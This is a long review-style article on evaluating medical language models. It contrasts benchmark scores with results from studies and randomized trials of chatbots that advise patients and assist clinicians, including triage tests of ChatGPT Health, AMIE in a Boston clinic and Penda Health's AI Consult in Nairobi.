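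Both companies objected. According to the medical publisher JMIR, OpenEvidence alleged "a massive undisclosed conflict of interest and irredeemable methodological flaws" and asked the journal to retract the paper. A conflict of interest would be a reason to repeat the study independently, but it would not by itself explain the ratings given by physicians who didn't know which system they were judging.

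These ratings are the best of the three comparisons, because real questions are less likely to be in the training data and doctors graded the answers. But the ratings measure how an answer reads to a physician who isn't treating the patient. Raters may favor long, fluent answers, while a doctor between appointments may want two lines and a reference. The result is a good reason to doubt that a model labeled as medical will always give better answers, but it doesn't show that patients do better when their doctors use a general model.

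### What the recommended care would cost

A model can give answers that physicians rate highly and still recommend too much care. Jeremy Goldhaber-Fiebert of Stanford, Dvir Aran of the Technion and colleagues gave 24 AI systems the notes from 200 real outpatient and emergency visits and asked each system for a treatment plan. They priced every test and referral at 2026 Medicare rates. The AI plans cost an average of $314 per visit, compared with $97 for the treating physicians' plans (Stanford Health Policy, *Comparative Cost of Care Recommended by LLMs vs. Treating Physicians*, 2026).

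Extra tests and referrals contributed about equally to the difference. The physician ordered no tests in two-thirds of the visits, and in those visits every AI system recommended some. The systems also recommended nearly twice as many new medications as the physicians did. Telling the systems to consider cost reduced the difference but did not eliminate it, and specialized medical systems recommended no less care than general ones.

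The study measured cost, not health, so some of the additional tests might have found something the physician missed. The physicians had also examined the patients, which can make a test unnecessary, while the systems had only the notes. It would be unfair to conclude that $217 per visit was wasted, but the physicians often ordered nothing, which the systems hardly ever did.

Grading methods may encourage models to recommend unnecessary care. If a case in *CardioBench* has four required key points, a reply that includes all four scores 100% on that measure, even if it also recommends six unnecessary tests. A benchmark that doesn't subtract points for needless care will favor longer lists of recommendations.

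### Can a score justify deployment?

In *Benchmarks Cannot Establish Deployment Readiness of Clinical AI*, Zhang, Jeong and colleagues (2026) argue that developers should use benchmarks to find promising models but never to justify using one on patients. They want that justification to come from prospective studies, and they want policies that reward developers for doing them. They argue that some systems with excellent scores have failed in practice, while others with modest scores have helped patients. An example of the latter is the first version of Epic's sepsis model, which ranked patients poorly but had favorable results in a randomized trial.

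In one version of their abstract, they claim that benchmarks "fundamentally cannot establish deployment readiness", and in another, that benchmarks "often tell us very little" about it. The weaker claim fits the evidence on MedQA well. The stronger one depends on what happens after the model answers, because a fixed set of questions cannot test whether a patient would misunderstand the advice or a doctor would ignore it. In *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions*, Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2026) estimate from one trial that better benchmarks could close only about half of the benchmark-to-deployment gap.

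Benchmark developers reply that without benchmarks there would often be no evidence. A hospital can run a benchmark in an afternoon, repeat it for each new version and compare twenty models on identical cases. A randomized trial may take two years, by which time the developer has usually replaced the model. Alaa and colleagues expect benchmarks to remain the easiest way to test models. They suggest hospitals check public benchmarks against their own records and publish the results, which would not require patient data to leave the hospital.

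Some evidence also suggests that comparisons between models carry over to other tasks and datasets. *Rethinking How We Evaluate Methodological Progress in Health AI* (2026) compared methods for making predictions from health data. The methods ranked in much the same order on randomly generated tasks as on clinically meaningful ones, and largely in the same order on a second dataset. If that holds widely, a benchmark needn't resemble clinical work to identify the better method. But the study covered only two datasets, all its tasks used stored data, and according to the paper, decisions about deployment still need clinically meaningful tests.

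The two sides disagree less about deployment than their titles suggest. *RESPClinBench* (2026), a benchmark for lung medicine, warns that its scores "do not justify autonomous diagnosis or treatment". It advises hospitals to test the exact version they will use, begin with a silent trial and repeat the validation after each update.

Researchers still disagree about how much a high score should count. Reiter (2026), in *AI in Healthcare*, thinks benchmarks can weed out very bad systems but can't identify good ones. On that view, a hospital choosing between models that score 75 and 85 on a realistic benchmark should ignore the difference. Most benchmark builders would tell it to try the higher-scoring model first. Their advice seems reasonable for deciding what to test next, because a trial has to start with some model and even a weak signal is better than none. Neither side has enough evidence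 to say how often the higher-scoring model would be better for patients.

### Evidence that would show a benchmark predicts clinical results

Miglioretti and colleagues compared radiologists' scores on mammography test sets with their clinical records. An equivalent study of language models would need several systems whose benchmark scores clearly differ. Researchers would choose a patient outcome in advance, randomly assign clinicians or patients to the systems, and test whether the systems with higher scores produced better outcomes.

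Having only a few systems to compare makes it hard to test whether benchmark scores predict outcomes. With six systems, the rank correlation between scores and outcomes would have to reach about 0.89 before chance became an unlikely explanation, and few hospitals would agree to run six at once. Researchers could get more data from each system by comparing types of case, as Alaa's team did with MedQA topics. If the benchmark predicts outcomes, a model that scores badly on kidney disease should also give advice that leads to more harm in patients with kidney disease.

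A cheaper first step would be a silent trial in which all the systems answer questions about the same incoming patients and specialists later judge the answers against what happened. This would show whether the benchmark predicts accuracy on live records.

In either design, the medical benchmark should predict results better than a general one. If a school mathematics benchmark predicts them equally well, the medical questions add no predictive value. Researchers would also need to repeat the check with later models, since a benchmark that predicts well today may stop doing so once developers train models to score highly on it.

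## 2024 to 2026: language models advising patients

A benchmark question gives a language model all the facts of a case, but a patient who asks a chatbot for advice has to decide which symptoms to mention, understand the answer and choose what to do. Mistakes at any of these steps can make the result worse than the model's benchmark score suggests, and researchers can measure them only by including people in the test.

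### Ten scenarios and 1,298 people

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) report a study of 1,298 UK adults, run between August and October 2024. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about someone falling ill at home and revised them until all three agreed on the best action, on a five-step scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors, who didn't know the intended answers, listed the conditions each scenario might involve.

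Participants read a scenario as if it were happening to them, chose an action and named the medical conditions behind their choice. The team randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group that could use whatever they would normally use at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went directly to a trusted site, usually the National Health Service's. Each group gave 600 responses. The team also gave the scenarios directly to the models.

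| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right action |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 94.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 alone | 99.2% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ alone | 90.8% | 55.5% |
| Average of the models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Participants using the models | less than 34.5% | less than 44.2% |

The control group had 1.76 times the chatbot users' odds of naming a relevant condition (95% confidence interval 1.45 to 2.13). If chatbot users were right 34% of the time, the control group was right about 48% of the time. The groups did not differ significantly in choosing an action, and all of them tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was.

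The scoring probably exaggerates the gap between 95% and 34%. An answer was correct if any one of the named conditions was on the doctors' list, and wrong guesses didn't lower the score. Participants named 1.33 conditions on average, so a model that listed several had more chances to be right. The choice of action doesn't have this problem, because every answer was one of five options. The gap there was 12 points. The comparison with the control group is also fairer, since both groups answered the same questions in the same way.

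### What happened in the conversations

The models mentioned at least one relevant condition in 66% to 73% of conversations, compared with about 95% when they received the full scenario. Some of the necessary information therefore never reached the models. Participants then named a relevant condition only about half as often as the models had.

Participants were poor at picking out the right suggestions. The models offered an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34% of these were correct. Of the conditions in participants' final answers, 38.7% were correct, which is only slightly better than picking from the models' suggestions at random.

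Bean and colleagues also read 30 transcripts, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16, the user's first message left out important information, and in seven of those the user supplied more later. Some users asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which limited what the model was likely to suggest. The models also made mistakes. Two users described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words, but one was told to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

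Neither exam questions nor simulated patients reliably predicted these results. On 236 MedQA examination questions about the same conditions, models sometimes scored above 80% where their users scored below 20%. The team also had GPT-4o play the patient in 300 simulated conversations. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people did. The scenarios in which they struggled to name a condition were not the ones in which real people struggled, and for choosing an action the two groups' difficulties were only weakly related.

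The participants were not ill, and they earned £2.25 for taking part. A person with a real headache knows where it hurts and has a strong reason to keep asking questions, but may be frightened or confused, so it isn't clear whether real patients would do better or worse. The three models are also old. Bean and colleagues expected newer ones to score higher on benchmarks but did not know whether users would benefit.

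### Dividing up the gap

Raman and colleagues used this trial's data to estimate how much each difference between a benchmark and real use contributes to the gap. They started from the benchmark result and removed its simplifying assumptions one at a time.

| What the test involves | Relevant condition identified | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors' full description, one message | 95% | |
| Patients' own wording, one message | 83% | 12 points |
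| Patients' own wording, whole conversation | 64% | 19 points |
| The user gives the final answer | 34% | 30 points |

The losses of 12 and 19 points come from what Raman and colleagues call task assumptions, which are assumptions that the test conversations resemble real ones. Researchers can check these by collecting real conversations, and a better benchmark could include patients' wording and several turns. The last 30 points come from an outcome assumption, that the model's answer is the final decision. No set of stored conversations can test that assumption. Another outcome assumption is that a stand-in measure, such as how helpful users find the advice, tracks their health.

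In this calculation, task assumptions account for 31 of the 61 points, so the team concluded that better benchmarks could close only about half the gap. But the size of each loss depends on the order of the steps. Suppose the models would have scored 90% in a conversation with someone who used the doctors' wording. If the calculation started with the conversation, it would attribute 5 points to the conversation and 26 to the patients' wording, instead of 19 and 12, though the total would still be 31.

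The half-and-half split also depends on calculating the effect of users' decisions last. In that step, users kept about 53% of the correct answers (34/64). If they had kept the same share when the models were right 95% of the time, they would have scored about 50%. Calculating that effect first would attribute 45 points to users' decisions and 16 to wording and conversation, so better benchmarks could close about a quarter of the gap. Raman and colleagues describe their method as a rough way to decide which assumptions to test first, and it is more useful for that than for estimating how much of the gap benchmarks can close.

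They also propose BenchmarkCards, a form on which a benchmark's designers state who wrote the cases, whether each case contains all the necessary information, whether the model gets one message or several, who makes the final decision and what outcome the score measures. A hospital would then mark which of these hold for its own patients. Almost none would hold for the scenarios in Bean's study. The cards would make mismatches easy to see before anyone bought a system, but the team has not yet tested whether they change decisions.

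### ChatGPT Health and the 52% figure

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, on January 7, 2026. Two days later, researchers began testing how well it handled triage, the decision about how urgently someone needs care. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) reported that it under-triaged 52% of emergencies, recommending less urgent care than the patient needed.

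The team wrote 30 cases, each in one version with only symptoms and history and another that added measurements such as blood results. They varied the patient's race and sex, whether a friend had commented on the symptoms, and whether the patient had trouble getting care, which gave 16 variants of each version and 960 responses. Each time, ChatGPT Health had to choose between staying at home (A), seeing a doctor within weeks (B), seeing one within 24 to 48 hours (C) and going to the emergency department now (D).

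The 52% under-triage rate comes from 64 responses, 33 of which recommended care within 24 to 48 hours. The 64 responses covered two cases, a severe asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood when the body lacks insulin). Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. In a separate test of four textbook emergencies, including stroke and meningitis, ChatGPT Health chose the emergency department in all 128 responses. Combining the two tests would give an under-triage rate of 17%, so the rate depends heavily on which emergencies the researchers include.

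Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, replied that the figure also depends on how the chatbot is prompted to answer. The original prompt told the chatbot to reply with a single letter, use only the information in the message and ask no clarifying questions. The team tested six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on one variant of each of the 60 original vignettes. They used the original prompt and several alternatives, including a rewrite in a patient's own style that the models could answer freely or with one letter.

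The table shows how many responses under-triaged the four emergency vignettes. Two language models judged the free-text answers, and a range means they disagreed.

| | ChatGPT Health, original study | Six models, original prompt | Six models, patient style, free text | Six models, patient style, one letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ketoacidosis, with measurements | 5 of 16 | 0 of 12 | 0 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
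| Ketoacidosis, symptoms only | 0 of 16 | 0 of 12 | 6–9 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| Asthma, with measurements | 13 of 16 | 0 of 12 | 4–5 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| Asthma, symptoms only | 15 of 16 | 8 of 12 | 12 of 12 | 10 of 12 |
| Total | 52% | 17% | 50% | 21% |

In free text, the six models usually told patients in the two symptom-only cases to be seen the same day. For ketoacidosis, they also told patients to go to the emergency department if a glucose or ketone test was high or they couldn't do one. The four-letter scale has no option for that advice, and the judges scored it as C. Scored this way, the models seem to do as badly as ChatGPT Health. When they had to answer the same messages with a letter, they nearly always chose D for ketoacidosis and for asthma with measurements. Across all 60 vignettes, 60% of the free-text answers gave advice that depended on something the patient still had to check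 or report.

The format can also have the opposite effect. In an earlier experiment with a newly written asthma case, three of five models chose the emergency department in 0% to 24% of runs when they had to pick a letter, and in every run when they could answer freely. The first version of the reply contained only that set of experiments and argued that natural wording restores the models' performance. The revised version withdraws this as a general claim because, on the 60 original vignettes, the models scored 78.7% with patient-style wording and free text, and 81.8% with the original prompt.

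Fraile Navarro and colleagues also object that the symptom-only vignettes are the full ones with the measurements removed and the correct answer unchanged. Someone who knows they have type 1 diabetes would normally have a glucose reading. This is a fair criticism, and it fits the results of the six models, whose errors on the original prompt were all on the symptom-only asthma case. But it doesn't explain ChatGPT Health's results, because the product under-triaged 18 of 32 emergency responses with measurements and 15 of 32 without them.

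The reply did not test ChatGPT Health, which wasn't available in the team's region, and it used only one of the 16 variants of each vignette. ChatGPT Health had made one error (25%) on those same four prompts, so the like-for-like comparison is 25% against 17%. Four responses are far too few to distinguish the two rates.

The 52% figure is therefore a poor estimate of how often ChatGPT Health misses emergencies in actual use. The original study is still good evidence that, under exam conditions in January 2026, ChatGPT Health repeatedly rated one serious asthma attack as less urgent than three physicians did. The three physicians' rating is also open to dispute, because the physician who reviewed answers for the reply did not think that a patient who could still speak in full sentences necessarily needed the emergency department.

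Another of the original findings does not depend on how triage letters are scored. ChatGPT Health can show a banner linking to a suicide crisis line. For a patient who had thought about taking a lot of pills, the banner appeared in all 16 responses when the vignette described only symptoms, but in none of the 16 when it also included normal blood results. Ramaswamy and colleagues then tested more cases of suicidal thinking, and the banner appeared for only 4 of 14 vignettes.

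### Other tests of triage

Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues (2026) found far fewer missed emergencies in *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots*, which tested the chatbots on 112 psychiatric vignettes with a similar four-level scale. The chatbots under-triaged in 23 of 415 responses to emergencies (5.5%, 95% confidence interval 1.8% to 15.9%), again always by recommending care within 24 to 48 hours.

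Of 786 wrong answers, 763 were too urgent, and the chatbots that missed the fewest emergencies tended to exaggerate urgency the most. The chatbots generally ranked the cases in the right order but set their cut-offs for urgency too low, so raising them might correct much of the error, as with the sepsis scores. They were right on only 19.6% of cases that needed care within a week, compared with the 25% expected from random guessing. ChatGPT Health, by contrast, had been most accurate on cases of intermediate urgency, so neither pattern seems to hold for chatbots in general.

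The answer format mattered little in the psychiatric test. The chatbots recognized 96.2% of emergencies when they gave a one-sentence recommendation with no list of options, compared with 94.4% when they chose a letter. But a language model wrote the patients' messages, which contained every relevant fact and had a median length of 564 words. Few people in a crisis would write that much or know what to include. The test therefore measures performance before any of the losses in Raman's decomposition occur.

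Results also differ between products. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* tested newer models on questions about breathing problems. Among 50 high-risk responses from each model, the under-triage rate was 8% for ChatGPT-5.5, 16% for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 22% for Grok 4.1. According to Weilnhammer and colleagues, the specialized tool OpenEvidence under-triaged 12.5% of emergencies in the vignettes from the ChatGPT Health study.

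Under-triage can also mean different things on different scales. *Beyond Acuity Accuracy* (Heerschap, Foote and colleagues, 2026) tested two triage tools on 10,030 emergency department records, using the five-level scale that American hospitals use to decide who is seen first. A prompted language model under-triaged 13% of patients, and a version with added rules under-triaged 30%. Among the most critically ill patients, even the better tool under-triaged 67%, but nearly all of those errors were by one level, and the second level is still very urgent. A chatbot that sent all these patients straight to the hospital would have given them the right advice but still scored badly on this scale.

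### One hundred patients in a Boston clinic

None of these triage tests involved a patient talking to a chatbot. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested Google's AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer) with people who had booked urgent appointments at a primary care clinic in Boston. Earlier studies of AMIE had used actors trained to play patients.

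Between April and November 2025, 100 adults each had a text conversation with AMIE up to five days before their appointment. The system asked about their symptoms and suggested possible diagnoses to discuss with their doctor or nurse practitioner, who received the transcript and a summary. A physician watched every conversation live and could stop it if the patient was in danger or distress, if the advice might cause harm, or if the patient asked. Afterwards, the physician talked to the patient and corrected any mistakes.

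The supervisors stopped none of the conversations but clarified or corrected something three times. This is encouraging, but if 3% of such conversations needed stopping, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing none in 100. The clinic's staff had already ruled out emergencies, and the study excluded pregnant patients and those with mental health complaints, so it provides little evidence about whether AMIE would recognize an emergency, which was the main question in the ChatGPT Health dispute.

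To measure accuracy, three physicians who had not seen AMIE's output reviewed the records of 98 patients eight weeks after the visit and settled on a final diagnosis for each. AMIE's list of up to seven possible diagnoses included the final diagnosis, or something very close, in 88 cases (90%). The match was among the first three in 73 cases and first in 55.

These figures may be somewhat too high. For 52 patients, no test had confirmed the diagnosis, so the reference answer was largely the judgement of clinicians who might have read AMIE's suggestions first. A suggestion that influenced the clinician would count as correct. AMIE's accuracy tended to be higher for these patients, but it was still high for the 46 whose diagnosis a test had confirmed.

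Physicians who didn't know the source of each plan also compared AMIE's diagnoses and treatment plans with those of the clinic's staff. They found no significant difference in the quality of the diagnoses or the safety and appropriateness of the plans, but rated the staff's plans as more practical and cost-effective. With 98 patients, the lack of a significant difference doesn't show that the two were equally good. The comparison was also uneven, because the staff could examine the patient, read the medical record and use AMIE's transcript, while AMIE had only the conversation.

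Staff found the preparation helpful in 75% of the 44 cases where they completed a survey and had read the material, but every patient in the study used AMIE. Without a control group, the study can't show that AMIE made diagnoses more accurate, saved time or improved anyone's health. It also can't show that AMIE would be safe without a physician watching. Brodeur and colleagues present the study as a test of feasibility, and it is good evidence that a clinic can run such a system under close supervision. It also gives some evidence of a gap between benchmarks and deployment, because the real patients tended to rate AMIE's conversations lower than the actors had in earlier studies.

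### Randomized studies with people seeking care

In Bean's trial, users led the conversation and often left out information. In *SymptomAI*, Breda, Yousif and colleagues (2026) tested whether a chatbot does better when it asks the questions. They randomly assigned 13,917 Fitbit app users, who described their own symptoms, to one of five versions of a Google chatbot. In one version, the user led the conversation, while the other four drew out more information before giving a final list of possible diagnoses.

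All four versions that interviewed the user were more accurate than the one the user led. The versions that asked standard medical questions included the right diagnosis in their top five in 77.5% of cases, compared with 72.1% for those that chose their own questions, a difference that could be due to chance. The advantage of interviewing suggests that developers can reduce the accuracy loss that Raman and colleagues attribute to conversation, without waiting for models with more medical knowledge.

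The right diagnosis here means the one users said a health professional had given them, and only 1,228 of the 13,917 (9%) reported one. The study therefore leaves out most people who recovered on their own or never saw a doctor. The chatbot's lists were more accurate than those of clinicians who read the same conversations, but the clinicians couldn't ask questions or examine the patients. The study measured what the chatbot suggested, while the largest loss in Raman's decomposition came from what users did with a chatbot's suggestions.

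*A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (Tan, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) came closer to measuring the effect on users. It compared a chatbot that guided people through preparing for a medical appointment with a plain chatbot built on the same model. After the conversation, 73.8% of those who used the guided chatbot felt prepared, compared with 57.0% of those who used the plain one. But clinicians' ratings of the conversations were not significantly correlated with how the users felt, so neither measure can substitute for the other. The analysis covered 802 of the 5,960 people randomized, because most never started a conversation. The study also had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether using one is better than writing a list of questions on paper.

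*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial that randomized 2,069 patients waiting to see a specialist to use a chatbot called PreA alone, to use it with help from staff, or not to use it. PreA took the patient's history and wrote a report for the specialist. Consultations lasted an average of 3.1 minutes when patients had used PreA alone and 4.4 minutes when they had not used it. Specialists rated the coordination of care much higher (3.7 compared with 1.7), and patients found it easier to communicate. Patients who used PreA alone did as well as those who had help.

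This study is the best evidence here that a chatbot can improve real appointments, and its comparison with usual care makes it stronger than the Boston study. But its main outcomes were process measures and opinions. A consultation 1.3 minutes shorter helps a busy clinic. It also helps patients if the specialist only skipped questions that PreA had already asked, but the consultation would be just as short if the specialist relied on a report that had missed something.

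## 2024 to 2026: language models assisting clinicians

In an early randomized trial, physicians gained very little from using a chatbot. One would expect them to benefit more than most patients, because they know which facts about a case matter and can better judge a model's answer.

### Physicians with GPT-4, and GPT-4 alone

In late 2023, Goh, Gallo and colleagues gave 50 US physicians an hour to work through up to six written cases (*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, 2024). Half could use GPT-4 as well as their usual resources, such as Google and medical reference sites, and the rest had only the usual resources. For each case, the physicians listed three possible diagnoses, the findings for and against each, a final diagnosis and the next steps. Graders scored the answers without knowing who had used GPT-4.

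Clinicians' median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. The adjusted difference was 2 percentage points (95% confidence interval −4 to 8), which is consistent with a modest benefit but not a large one. GPT-4 working alone scored 92%. The cases were unpublished, so benchmark contamination is unlikely to explain that score.

The scoring may explain part of the model's lead, because missing items earned no points and a model can write out every relevant finding in seconds, while physicians spent about nine minutes on a case. The researchers had also refined GPT-4's prompt beforehand, whereas 14 of the 50 physicians had used ChatGPT at most once. The model's 92% score is imprecise because it comes from three runs on six cases.

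Goh and colleagues suggested that better prompting might help physicians. Physicians may also have stuck to their first impressions or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted them. *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that the trial did not test any of these explanations.

In a later trial in Pakistan, all the physicians first took 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to recognize its mistakes. Those who then used GPT-4o scored 71% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 43% for those using conventional online resources, according to LUMS, the Lahore university whose researchers took part. The preprint, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, examines whether training improves reasoning when physicians have a model available. But both groups had the training, so the trial can't show how much of the 28-point gain depended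 on it. The model was also newer than the one in the US trial, and the control group's low score left more room to improve.

Another trial, *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*, gave 92 physicians five cases that revealed information in stages. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026) reports that the trial found a modest improvement, and suggests that benefits may be larger when physicians have training or the software is designed for collaboration. *From Tool to Teammate* describes a trial of one such design, a version of GPT-4 instructed to work through the diagnosis with the physician.

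### Two ways to use advice badly

Automation bias occurs when a clinician relies too much on a machine's advice and accepts a wrong answer they might otherwise have avoided. Under-use is the opposite mistake, in which a clinician ignores correct advice.

Suppose a doctor working alone would diagnose 70 of 100 cases correctly. A model gets 25 of the other 30 right, but it is wrong about five of the doctor's 70. If the doctor accepts a share *a* of the model's helpful corrections and a share *b* of its harmful ones, the number of correct diagnoses is

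70 + 25*a* − 5*b*.

A doctor who accepts one suggestion in five, regardless of merit, gets 74 right. One who always defers to the model gets 90, and one who could always tell good advice from bad would get 95. With this model, under-use causes far more errors than automation bias. With a weaker model that corrected ten errors and introduced ten, a doctor who couldn't tell good advice from bad would gain nothing, however often they followed it.

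Researchers can measure automation bias by planting errors in a model's recommendations. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a trial that compares physicians who receive some wrong recommendations with physicians who receive only correct ones. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, a model's suggestions helped less experienced physicians but not specialists, and the benefit was much smaller when the suggestions were biased.

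### AI Consult in Nairobi: better records

The trials above used written or simulated cases. Penda Health, a network of clinics in and around Nairobi, tested a language model during real appointments. Penda's patients mostly see clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma and often no senior colleague to consult.

The first version of AI Consult, Penda's tool, gave feedback only when a clinician clicked a button, and clinicians used it in about 60% of visits. The second version runs in the background, which avoids the low use that undermined the AI stethoscope trial. Whenever a clinician finishes a part of the record, such as the diagnosis or the prescription, the software sends it to GPT-4o. A green tick means no concerns, and a yellow bell offers optional advice. A red alert opens a window that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing.

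*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) studied 39,849 visits at 15 Penda clinics between January and April 2025. Penda had randomly given about half of its clinicians AI Consult. A panel of 108 physicians rated the records of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. After a one-month introduction, clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors (about 5.5 fewer per 100 visits) and 13% fewer treatment errors (about 7.2 fewer per 100 visits) than those without it.

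Those figures imply that the raters found a treatment error in more than half of the visits without AI, so their standard was strict. They also often disagreed. When two physicians rated the same record for whether it contained a treatment error, their agreement was 0.22 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Random disagreement like this usually makes a real effect harder to detect and seldom creates a false one.

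More seriously, the tool changed the records on which the raters relied. By the end of the study, the typical note was about 600 characters long with AI and 490 without it. The largest improvement was a 32% drop in history-taking and examination errors, which partly reflects what clinicians wrote down. The reduction in treatment errors was 13% when physicians rated the records and 22% when GPT-4.1 did. Korom and colleagues acknowledge that this difference may be because a language model had already checked the same notes.

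Managers also pushed clinicians to respond by coaching them individually and showing them how often they left red alerts unresolved compared with colleagues. The share of visits ending with an unresolved red alert fell to 20%, compared with 40% in the control group, where the software ran silently. In the first month, before this campaign, the reduction in treatment errors was only 4% and could have been due to chance.

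The study found no clear benefit to patients. Eight days after the visit, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group. The difference could be due to chance, and about 60% of patients did not answer the follow-up call. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, funded the study, and its staff helped write it.

### AI Consult in Nairobi: the randomized trial

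Four days after that study ended, a team that included some of the same researchers began a trial with treatment failure as its main outcome. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) randomized 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without AI Consult, and enrolled 9,691 of their patients. Treatment failure meant that within 14 days a patient returned with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis or death. Research assistants phoned patients on days 3 and 14, and physicians who did not know which group the patient was in judged each reported event.

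| | With AI | Without AI | Adjusted odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment failure | 2.2% | 2.0% | 0.77 (0.55 to 1.08) |
| Hospitalization or death | 0.3% | 0.4% | 0.77 (0.30 to 1.94) |
| Correct antibiotic use in patients with fever | 42% | 46% | 0.86 (0.48 to 1.55) |
| New diagnosis of high blood pressure | 4.7% | 5.5% | 0.85 (0.67 to 1.08) |
| Higher rating for diagnosis | | | 1.74 (1.28 to 2.36) |
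| Higher rating for treatment plan | | | 1.71 (1.25 to 2.34) |
| Higher rating for completeness of notes | | | 1.68 (1.24 to 2.27) |

The last three rows come from a panel of Kenyan family physicians who reviewed 2,000 records, and the results are consistent with the earlier study. But the tool did not clearly improve any of the actions the team checked, such as giving antibiotics correctly or testing before prescribing malaria drugs. Some of these comparisons were small, with only 315 patients in the antibiotic one, so they could have missed a moderate improvement.

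In the first row, slightly more patients had a treatment failure with AI, yet the adjusted ratio favors AI. This is probably because the two groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. Zimmerman, the busiest clinic, had 1,088 patients in the AI group and 401 in the control group, while Pipeline had 90 in the AI group and 585 in the control group. If more treatments fail at the clinics where AI patients were concentrated, the AI group will look worse even if the tool helps at every clinic. An invented example with two clinics gives the same overall rates as the trial.

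| | Failures with AI | Failures without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic with sicker patients | 60 of 2,000 (3.0%) | 40 of 1,000 (4.0%) |
| Clinic with healthier patients | 7 of 1,000 (0.7%) | 20 of 2,000 (1.0%) |
| Both clinics | 67 of 3,000 (2.2%) | 60 of 3,000 (2.0%) |

The adjusted analysis is the better estimate because it accounts for differences between clinics and between individual clinicians. It favored AI at 14 of the 16 clinics, but that count overstates how consistent the results were, because the statistical model pulls the results of clinics with few failures towards the average.

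The interval for the odds ratio runs from a 45% reduction to an 8% increase. In absolute terms, that is between 13 fewer and one more treatment failure per 1,000 patients, with a best estimate of five fewer. The trial therefore makes a large benefit or a substantial harm unlikely, but it cannot distinguish a small benefit from none.

Confirming a reduction of five treatment failures per 1,000 would take a much larger trial, with about 40,000 patients. The team had planned to detect a halving of failures, from 20 per 1,000 to 10, and halving the difference a trial must detect roughly quadruples the patients it needs. Hospitalizations and deaths are rarer than treatment failures, and Agweyu and colleagues estimate that detecting modest differences in them would take more than 100,000 patients. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, put the number needed to detect a meaningful difference at about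 139,000, according to Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026).

### What clinicians did with the red alerts

The Kenyan panel also reviewed 1,000 pieces of advice that came with red alerts. It rated 918 of them as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, 40 as neutral and 42 as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians fully followed the advice in 19.5% of cases, partly followed it in 57.3% and ignored it in 23.2%. The panel considered the clinicians' decision justified in only 284 cases.

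Since only 82 pieces of advice were neutral or worse, at least 634 of the 716 unjustified decisions involved good advice. Under-use was therefore a much larger problem than automation bias, at least for red alerts. The alert burden seen with sepsis software may have contributed, and some advice may have been impractical for reasons not in the record.

This review could not detect one form of automation bias, in which a green tick reassures a clinician who has made a mistake. In the earlier study, physicians found treatment errors in 34% of visits that ended with a green signal for treatment, half the rate for red, so a clinician who took green to mean the treatment was correct would often be wrong.

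Partial compliance also helps explain why better advice might hardly change patient outcomes. If 40% of visits triggered a red alert and clinicians fully followed a fifth of those alerts, they would fully follow the advice in 8% of visits. Even if this halved treatment failures in those visits, the overall failure rate would fall by only about 4%, assuming failures were equally common in all visits. The effect could be larger if red alerts identify the patients most at risk, or if partly following the advice also helps.

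### Four yardsticks in Nigeria

In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) studied 660 patients at two private clinics in Kano, Nigeria. Their design let them compare the views of people who read the patients' records with those of physicians who had examined the patients.

1. A community health worker interviewed the patient and wrote a plan with a diagnosis, tests and prescriptions.
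2. A language model commented on the plan, and the health worker wrote a revised version.
3. A physician examined the same patient independently and provided the actual treatment, so the model's advice never affected anyone's care.
4. The physician compared the health worker's two plans, in random order and without labels.

Health workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients and their diagnoses for 41%. They said the feedback helped them provide better care in 95% of visits.

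The team used four measures to test whether the changes were improvements: the examining physicians' ratings, agreement with those physicians' own plans, laboratory results, and ratings by academic physicians who read the records. Because of an early software error, the examining physicians' ratings cover only patients from the later part of the study. The academic physicians reviewed the records of 59 patients, chosen because the examining physician had seen serious potential harm in the first plan or a large difference between the two plans.

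| Yardstick | First plan | Revised plan |
|---|---|---|
| Examining physician found an error (450 patients) | 64% | 63% |
| Examining physician found an error (the 59 patients) | 93% | 90% |
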